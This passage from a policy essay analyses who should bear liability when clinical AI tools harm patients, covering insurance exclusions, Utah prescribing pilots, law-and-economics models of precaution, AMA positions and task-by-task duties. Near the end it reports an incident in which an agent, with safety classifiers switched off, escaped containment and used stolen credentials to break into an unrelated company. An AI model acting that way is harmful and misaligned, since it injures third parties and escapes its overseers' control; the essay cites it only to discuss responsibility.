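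Hospitals already buy many of their supplies through purchasing groups, and a group of two hundred small hospitals could ask for the terms one large hospital gets. The most useful requests would be a fixed model version, notice before it changes, and a higher liability cap for bodily injury. But the group would be negotiating with an integrator, which cannot safely promise 60 days' notice of an update if the model's developer promises it none.

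### Insurance for the hospital and the integrator

American doctors and hospitals carry malpractice insurance, which pays for legal defence and damages when a patient alleges negligent care. It generally covers a clinician's mistake even if software contributed to it, so the hospital in the discharge example would probably be covered unless its insurer had added an exclusion for AI. Coverage would be less certain if an agent acted with no clinician involved, because these policies mostly insure the professional services of named or licensed people.

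The integrator faces more risk. A general liability policy covers bodily injury but often excludes professional errors, while a technology errors policy covers faulty software but often excludes bodily injury. If a patient bleeds because software omitted a sentence, both policies may exclude the claim. An integrator should check for this gap before it promises to indemnify anyone.

Exclusions for AI are narrowing the first of these policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and injuries such as defamation if they arise from generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, has drafted an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, for several kinds of professional and management policy. Insurers don't have to adopt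 such wording, and customers can sometimes pay to have it removed.

Insurers have good reason to worry that one fault in an AI model could cause many losses at once. They rely on losses being mostly independent, so that premiums from many careful customers pay for a few accidents. If 500 hospitals use tools built on the same model, one bad update could injure patients at many of them in the same week. At $1 million each, 100 such injuries would cost $100 million, and a single insurer that had covered the integrator might have to pay it all.

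Some insurers sell cover designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. This kind of cover depends on how well the system performed when the insurer assessed it, and can pay out if performance later falls well below that level. It suits the discharge tool especially well, because the fifty invented patients described earlier would supply the starting measurement and the weekly runs would show when the tool had deteriorated. Neither of the developers' contracts gives the integrator much reason to test, but an insurer could do so by making those runs a condition of cover.

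### Utah's prescribing pilots

In two Utah pilots, the AI company takes on part of the care provider's role. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for a company that tests a product under agreed conditions.

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines used to treat chronic conditions. When the state announced the pilot in January 2026, the plan was for physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system renewed that class on its own. Doctronic's malpractice policy covers the AI system, much as a doctor's policy covers the doctor.

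Nolla Health's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further by letting an AI issue new prescriptions, though only for acne and only from a short list of topical treatments. Becker's Hospital Review described three stages that month. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

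Staged review limits harm while evidence accumulates, and it gives an insurer data for setting a premium. By the rule used earlier for discharge sheets, 100 cases without a serious error would show with about 95% confidence that the error rate was below 3%, and 500 would show that it was below 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% is probably good enough for an acne cream but would not be for warfarin. These figures assume that the reviewing physicians notice every error, which is more plausible when the error is a wrong choice from a short list than when it is a missing sentence.

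These arrangements are simpler for an injured patient because the company that runs the AI also provides the service, so nobody can argue that a hospital's clinician should have caught the mistake. Doctronic also has insurance, though the patient still depends on the policy's limits and exclusions, as any doctor's patient does.

A state's permission does not change a company's contract with a model developer. If either company built its system on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, the system's later stages could conflict with the developer's usage policies. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review a recommendation to start a medicine before the patient receives it, and Nolla's physicians stop doing so after the first 100 patients. Renewals are less clear, since Anthropic exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made, but somebody must still judge whether the old prescription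 remains suitable. OpenAI could grant an exception, but without one, the AI company might have to cover the developer's losses from a patient's claim despite the state's approval.

Review counts also become outdated when the model changes, because five hundred sound decisions by one version are weak evidence about the next. Utah and the insurers would therefore need to require new tests, or a return to full physician review, before the company switched models.

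## Which party should carry which duty?

A contract can move a loss to whichever party has less bargaining power, even if that party could not have prevented the injury. Economists who study accident law start with prevention and look for the arrangement that keeps down the combined cost of injuries and precautions.

### The least-cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that a loss should fall on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, often called the *least-cost avoider*. That party will take any precaution that costs less than the injuries it prevents, and no official has to identify those precautions in advance. Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test, saying that a court should look for the party best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them and to act on the comparison.

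The American Medical Association (AMA) reasons similarly. MedTech Dive reported an earlier AMA policy that AI developers "are in the best position to manage issues of liability" arising from system failures. The AMA's Jesse Ehrenfeld was less specific in a TechNation interview, where he thought the responsible party would in many cases be the developer, software vendor, implementer or buyer, and not the end user. In the discharge example, that includes everyone except the clinician and the patient, so the test does not identify which of them should be responsible.

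In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) and later work, the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell analysed accidents that two parties can each make less likely. Suppose the developer spends *x* on precautions, the hospitals spend *y*, the expected number of injuries is *p*(*x*, *y*), and each injury costs *L*. The best outcome minimises *x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*L*. Each party should keep adding precautions until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm, given what the other party is doing. Often that means both should take precautions.

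### Control, knowledge, profit and ability to pay

Control also matters when assigning duties, because liability can only change the behaviour of someone who is able to act differently. Knowledge matters for the same reason, but a law can transfer knowledge far more easily than control. For example, a law can require a developer to send a hospital a one-line notice that the model has changed, but it cannot enable the hospital to repair the model.

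Many people also think that whoever profits from an activity should pay for the injuries it causes. Shavell's work supports this on economic grounds, because a company that pays for all the harm it causes will give up uses that are not worth their risk, while one that pays only for carelessness may not. But all three parties benefit from the discharge tool, since the developer and integrator earn fees and the hospital saves its clinicians' time. The principle therefore divides the cost among them without showing who should run the tests.

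A company with too few assets to cover the harm it might cause can't fully compensate victims, and it also has too little reason to prevent the harm, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a bad update could cause $10 million of injuries and the integrator is worth $1 million, it will weigh the risk as if the injuries would total only $1 million. Compulsory insurance corrects this only if the insurer charges careless companies more.

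Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, bases responsibility on fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) traces the human decisions behind an AI system's output through five layers: the choice of training objective, the training itself, deployment, the user's prompt, and subsequent monitoring. Each actor's share of responsibility depends on how specific its intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. This approach suits a court judging a single past injury, and it means that people can still be held responsible for a surprising output.

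A specific intention is a poor guide to which party could most easily have prevented the harm, though. The integrator deliberately asked for concise sheets, while the developer had no intention about warfarin. Hilbert's test would probably put more of the blame on the integrator, even though only the developer could have given notice of the update. The developer's share would depend on how broadly a court described the foreseeable harm.

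### One model and a hundred hospitals

This example uses invented figures and leaves out the integrator for now. One model serves 100 hospitals, each of which discharges 10,000 patients a year. One discharge in 100,000 leads to an injury that costs $1 million, so the hospitals together can expect ten injuries a year. The developer could halve the risk by spending $2 million a year on testing. Each hospital could cut whatever risk remains by 40% by spending $10,000 a year on local validation.

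| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Expected injuries | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 10 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Developer only | $2 million | 5 | $5 million | $7 million |
| Hospitals only | $1 million | 6 | $6 million | $7 million |
| Both | $3 million | 3 | $3 million | $6 million |

Taken alone, the hospitals' local validation prevents $4 of harm per dollar spent, and the developer's testing prevents $2.50. A court looking for a single least-cost avoider might therefore choose the hospitals. But if only the hospitals act, the cost is $1 million a year higher than if both sides act, and three more patients are injured.

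Suppose the hospitals bear all the losses and the developer bears none. A hospital that does nothing expects to lose $100,000 a year. Validation costs $10,000 and cuts that loss by $40,000, so the hospital will validate. If the developer also tested, the hospital's expected loss would fall from $60,000 to $30,000. Testing would cost $2 million and save the 100 hospitals $3 million in total, but no single hospital would spend $2 million to save $30,000. The developer would also gain nothing from testing unless somebody paid for it.

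Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that parties who can bargain without cost will reach the efficient result whichever of them is legally liable. Here, any payment between $20,000 and $30,000 from each hospital would leave everyone better off. But a hospital that refuses to pay still receives the tested model. As few as 67 hospitals could cover the programme by paying just under $30,000 each, so every hospital has reason to hope that others will pay.

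Bargaining also costs money. If each hospital's deal cost the developer $10,000 in lawyers' time, the amount assumed earlier for special contract terms, 100 deals would cost $1 million, the whole net gain from the testing. A hospital would also find it hard to check that the developer had tested as promised.

An agreement is more likely when fewer parties have to make it. An integrator that sells to all 100 hospitals could add about $20,000 to each subscription and make one agreement with the developer, and a purchasing group could do the same. The developer could also sell the tested version only to hospitals that pay a higher price. That would end the free-riding, but patients at the hospitals that declined would get discharge sheets from the untested model.

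### Why dividing the damages is not enough

If the developer had to pay for every injury, it would test, because spending $2 million would save it $5 million. But the hospitals would have no financial reason to validate, and the total would again be $7 million. The developer could pay the hospitals to validate if it could confirm that 100 hospitals had done the work properly.

Splitting the losses equally leaves the total at $7 million. If the hospitals validate, the developer's testing would prevent $3 million of losses. The developer would save only half of that, $1.5 million, so it would not spend the $2 million that testing costs.

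No other split of the losses works either. If the hospitals validate, the developer must bear at least two thirds of the losses for testing to pay for itself. If the developer tests, the hospitals must bear at least half for validation to pay for itself, and those shares add up to more than 100%. Bengt Holmström proved a general result of this kind in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982): when a team's members divide the whole result among themselves, each gets only part of the benefit of their own effort and so puts in too little.

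Negligence can avoid this problem because what a party owes depends on its own failure instead of a percentage. Suppose the law requires the developer to test and each hospital to validate, and each pays for the injuries that its own failure causes. A developer that skipped its tests would owe $3 million for the three extra injuries, so it is better off spending $2 million on testing. A hospital that skipped validation would expect to owe $20,000 to save $10,000. The developer therefore tests, the hospitals validate, and the total cost falls to $6 million. Shavell showed that negligence rules can produce this result in general if courts set the right standard of care.

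This rule has two weaknesses. Three patients a year are still injured, and they are owed nothing because nobody was negligent. The rule also works only if injured patients can prove what caused their injuries. In the example, the developer's testing halves the risk, so the chance that it would have saved any particular patient is 50%, and American civil courts generally require more than 50%. Unless the records showed what had gone wrong, every claim against the developer could fail. So could every claim against a hospital, whose validation would have prevented only 40% of the remaining injuries. The developer would then have no financial reason to test.

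Hilbert proposes that when an AI system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, the product should be presumed defective unless the company proves otherwise. He also points to the US scheme for radiation exposure, which compensates people if the exposure is as likely as not to have caused their illness. Under that standard, the patient's claim against the developer would narrowly succeed, but the claim against the hospital would still fail.

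Even with easier proof, most injured patients never sue. Localio, Lawthers and colleagues estimated in *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (1991) that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries in New York hospitals led to a malpractice claim. In the worked example, skipping the tests is cheaper if fewer than two thirds of the injuries that testing would have prevented lead to payment.

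Shavell argues in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that regulation works better where companies can escape suit or cannot pay, and liability works better where companies know more about the risk than officials do. All these conditions apply to AI in hospitals. This supports a basic testing duty that a regulator can enforce before anyone is hurt, with liability also covering risks that officials have not anticipated.

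### Shielding the professional or relying on one

On 29 October 2026 the AMA published a framework for clinical AI liability that covers "decisions, actions and failures" (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Vaidya reports that the framework gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate duties, and that the AMA argues physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control. Yesil (2026), a physician who runs a health AI company, writes in *AMA AI Liability Shift Exposes EHR Logging Deficits* that under the framework human oversight cannot make up for inadequate design or missing evidence. Yesil concludes that a physician's signature no longer shields a health system from liability, which goes too far, since the AMA cannot change the law. The principle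 about oversight, however, fits the experiments in which clinicians missed errors in plausible AI advice.

The AMA's November policy would go beyond assigning duties and legally shield physicians who use a product as intended. One reason, according to *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), is that an AI system might recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician might be unable to verify the information it used.

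The shield fits poorly with the AMA's other demands. A June 2026 policy requires that tools be "used at the direction of the treating physician", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage* reports that the AMA also opposes autonomous and semiautonomous AI replacing physicians. People who insist on directing a tool are usually responsible for how they use it, and a clinician with complete protection has less reason to read the draft.

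Physicians can reply that they direct a tool's use but have no say in its design. They can also cite Liu and Wu's experiment, in which physicians who read that they bore full responsibility diagnosed no better than the control group. The shield's effect then depends largely on what "as intended" means. If the intended use of the discharge tool includes checking the sheet against the list of medicines, the shield protects only clinicians who did so, which is close to ordinary negligence law. If using the tool for discharge sheets is enough, the shield also protects a clinician who signed without reading.

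The opposite view is that the professional should stay responsible, as the RISE Act and the developers' usage policies largely assume. A clinician has a licence, insurance and knowledge of the patient, and the patient knows whom to sue. Keeping one person responsible also spares the patient from waiting while several companies blame each other.

The worked example shows what this would cost. Suppose reading a sheet carefully takes two extra minutes of a clinician's time, at $150 an hour. For a million sheets that comes to $5 million a year. If neither the developer nor the hospitals take any precautions, the expected loss is $10 million, and careful reading is worthwhile if it catches more than half of the dangerous omissions. If both do their part, the remaining loss is $3 million, and careful reading of every sheet would cost more than it saved even if clinicians caught everything. (It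 would also catch other kinds of error, which this leaves out.)

Defenders of professional responsibility can answer that nobody needs to read every sheet with the same care. In the earlier example, one patient in 200 received a risky combination of drugs. Reading only those 5,000 sheets carefully would cost about $25,000, and would save twelve times that if it prevented a tenth of the remaining $3 million loss. But the clinician can hardly be expected to find those sheets by reading them all. The integrator could pick them out with a conventional drug database. The case for professional responsibility is therefore much stronger when another company has a duty to direct the professional's attention.

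### Concentrating the loss or pooling it

The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on the harms of consumer technology, would treat AI systems as products and focus liability on developers. There are few leading developers, they can afford to pay damages, and each can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The approach works best for chatbots that people use directly, since there is no hospital or school between the developer and the person who is hurt.

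If a developer had to pay for all the harm its tool caused in a hospital, it would also pay for mistakes it could not see, such as a ward giving the tool to untrained staff. Hospitals might also stop validating the tool, and the table shows the harm that can follow. Supporters can answer that a new duty on developers need not release anyone else. Hospitals already owe their patients reasonable care, so the law would only be adding the missing duty on developers. This is a good answer as long as the law leaves the hospital's own duties in place. It is less helpful in deciding how much a developer should pay when the model was sound and the integrator's instructions caused the omission.

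*Common enterprise liability* avoids that dispute, at least for the patient. David Vladeck proposed it for driverless cars in *Machines without Principals* (2014). The law would treat the companies that contributed to a car as one enterprise and make them jointly liable, so an injured person would not have to prove which one failed. Hannah Sullivan and Scott Schweikart discussed the idea for medical AI in the *AMA Journal of Ethics* in 2019. The patient in the discharge example could sue the developer, the integrator and the hospital together, and would need to show only that the tool caused the bleed.

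Under this rule, a careful hospital could have to pay for harm caused by a developer's carelessness, and a developer could have to cover a bankrupt integrator's share. If the members split the damages, their incentives to prevent harm would be as weak as under the equal split above. Developers might also refuse to supply health care providers, as makers of raw materials began to do with implant manufacturers.

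Most of these objections concern how the companies divide the loss among themselves, and the rule for that can differ from the rule for liability to the patient. The companies could pay the patient jointly and then recover the money from whichever of them had skipped its task. They hold the logs, so they can establish what happened far more cheaply than the patient can. Hilbert models this on the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, under which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. One of the companies could still go bankrupt, which is a reason to require integrators to carry insurance.

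Hilbert also suggests pooled funds, which could compensate patients who get nothing under negligence law. The United States taxes every vaccine dose to pay for vaccine injuries, and about 60% of the fund's awards come through settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine was the cause. Nuclear operators must also contribute to a common pool. In the worked example, a charge of $3 per discharge would cover the three injuries that happen when everyone takes precautions. But a flat charge gives nobody a reason to be careful, so a fund for AI injuries would need some way to charge careless companies more. Hilbert presents these funds as a complement to fault-based liability.

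### Dividing the work by task

The party that can take one precaution at the lowest cost may be unable to take another, which is a reason to assign duties task by task. The duties for the discharge tool would be divided as follows.

| Task | Who leads | What that party needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Developer for the model; integrator for the finished tool | Knowledge of the main uses; realistic invented patients |
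| Documenting limits | Developer, then integrator | Reports of failures in use |
| Notice of updates | Developer | An integrator that passes the notice on |
| Local validation | Hospital, or integrator for small hospitals | Test cases and time on the old version |
| Monitoring | Hospital and integrator together, with the developer | Records from every hospital |
| Incident reports | Hospital starts; integrator and developer investigate | Logs that identify the user and the model version |
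| Telling affected people | Hospital | The date of the fault and the versions involved |
| Compensation | All three towards the patient | Evidence of who skipped which task |

**Before release.** The developer cannot test a general-purpose model for every use, but it can test for faults that matter in many of them, such as dropping safety information when a user asks for a short answer. That fault would be as dangerous in an engineering manual as on a discharge sheet. The integrator has to test its own instructions together with the model. The developer should not spend $2 million to reduce a risk that the integrator could reduce by the same amount for $200,000 by testing only the discharge tool.

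Documentation should include test results. A hospital can't act on a disclaimer such as "Answers may be incomplete." If the integrator reports that the tool omitted a drug interaction warning in two of 1,000 test sheets, a pharmacist can decide which wards may use it.

**Notice of updates.** This is probably the least burdensome duty in the table, and only the developer can initiate it. The developer can notify every customer before a change, even without knowing whose products the change will harm, and let each customer decide whether to test again.

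How much local validation a hospital should do depends on its size. In the worked example, once the developer has tested the system, local validation prevents $2 of expected loss per discharge, so spending $10,000 on it is worthwhile only for a hospital with more than 5,000 discharges a year. Smaller hospitals, which currently test the least, should share the work with each other or have the integrator do it for them.

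The evidence that local validation and monitoring improve results is encouraging but thin. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter of an online guide for leaders of academic medical centres, describes a sepsis detection system at the Cleveland Clinic that covered more than 760,000 patient encounters. It found 46% more cases than the older tools and cut false alerts tenfold. The chapter says these results required rigorous validation before deployment and sustained monitoring afterwards. It adds that hospitals more often find that a vendor's reported accuracy does not hold for their own patients. The figures come from the clinic itself and compare a new system with old ones, so they do not show how much of the gain came from validation.

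**Monitoring and incident reports.** Both tasks need the institution and the companies behind the tool. Without precautions, each hospital in the worked example would average one injury every ten years, too few to reveal a pattern. All 100 hospitals together would average ten a year, enough for somebody to notice if the reports reach one place. The developer may see a model's drafts but does not learn which patients came back bleeding. Repeating the checks also matters. AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024) warned that constantly evolving language models may answer the same set of facts differently from one day to the next.

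The quality of a report depends on the records behind it. Yesil notes that clinical AI tools often read patients' charts through shared accounts, so nobody can tell from the logs which clinician used the tool. A hospital with such logs might never find out whether a clinician had seen the faulty draft, or whether the model or the way staff used it was at fault. The integrator can fix this by recording the user, the model version and the final text of each sheet.

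Hospitals and developers both fear that their reports will be used as evidence against them. The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps reports that doctors and hospitals make to recognised safety organisations out of most lawsuits. Congress wrote the protection for health care providers, so it probably doesn't cover a developer's own reports. Extending it to developers would encourage them to share what they find, but patients would lose some evidence, so the protection should not cover the underlying logs.

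After an injury, the hospital has to call the patients, who are more likely to answer a hospital than a software company. The integrator and the developer have to supply the dates within hours. The three should then compensate the patient jointly and later divide the cost among themselves according to the tasks each one skipped. A company that kept no records should have to show that its missing tests would have made no difference.

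### When an agent acts without review

If an AI agent sends the sheet without a clinician's review, the rate of one injury in 100,000 discharges no longer holds, because it counts only the errors that clinicians miss. If clinicians had been catching 60% of the dangerous omissions, the rate without them would be 2.5 in 100,000. The expected annual loss would then rise from $3 million to $7.5 million, even with the developer's testing and the hospitals' validation.

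If a routine review takes one minute, removing a million reviews would save the hospitals $2.5 million of clinical time but add $4.5 million of injuries. This result depends heavily on the assumption that clinicians catch 60% of the dangerous omissions. If they caught fewer than about 45%, the reviews would cost more than the injuries they prevented. A hospital should therefore measure its clinicians' catch rate, for instance by planting errors, before it lets an agent act alone. Some patients and physicians would want a person involved whatever the figures. Philip Bernard of the Texas Medical Association said that replacing physicians' decisions with autonomous agents would bring "the breakdown of the patient-physician relationship".

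Every other precaution becomes more valuable once a clinician no longer reviews the system's output. In the worked example, the size at which a hospital should do its own validation falls from 5,000 discharges a year to 2,000. The integrator has to build in checks to replace the clinician's, such as holding any message about a high-risk drug until a person has read it, logging each action and giving the hospital a way to stop the agent at once. The developer has to test how its model behaves when pursuing a goal, as well as what it writes.

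Hilbert describes an incident in which an operator switched off an AI agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw hacking ability. Trying to score higher, the agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to attack that company, but Hilbert argues that whoever sets a goal bears more responsibility when the agent pursues it in an unexpected way. By that reasoning, a hospital is responsible for the goals and permissions it gives an agent. An agent that is allowed to draft messages and book appointments can do much less damage than one that is also allowed to change prescriptions.

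Agency law, the basis of the case against Workday, fits this part of the problem fairly well. But Hilbert agrees that it does not clearly apply to the company that trained the model, so the developer's duties would still have to come from product liability or a statute.

The clinician's position changes most. A clinician who never saw the sheet cannot reasonably be responsible for checking it, and the hospital that chose to remove the review should take over that responsibility. Utah's prescribing pilots are simpler, because one company both runs the AI and provides the service. Before an agent bought from an integrator sends its first message, the hospital and the integrator should agree in writing which actions it may take alone and who can stop it at any hour.
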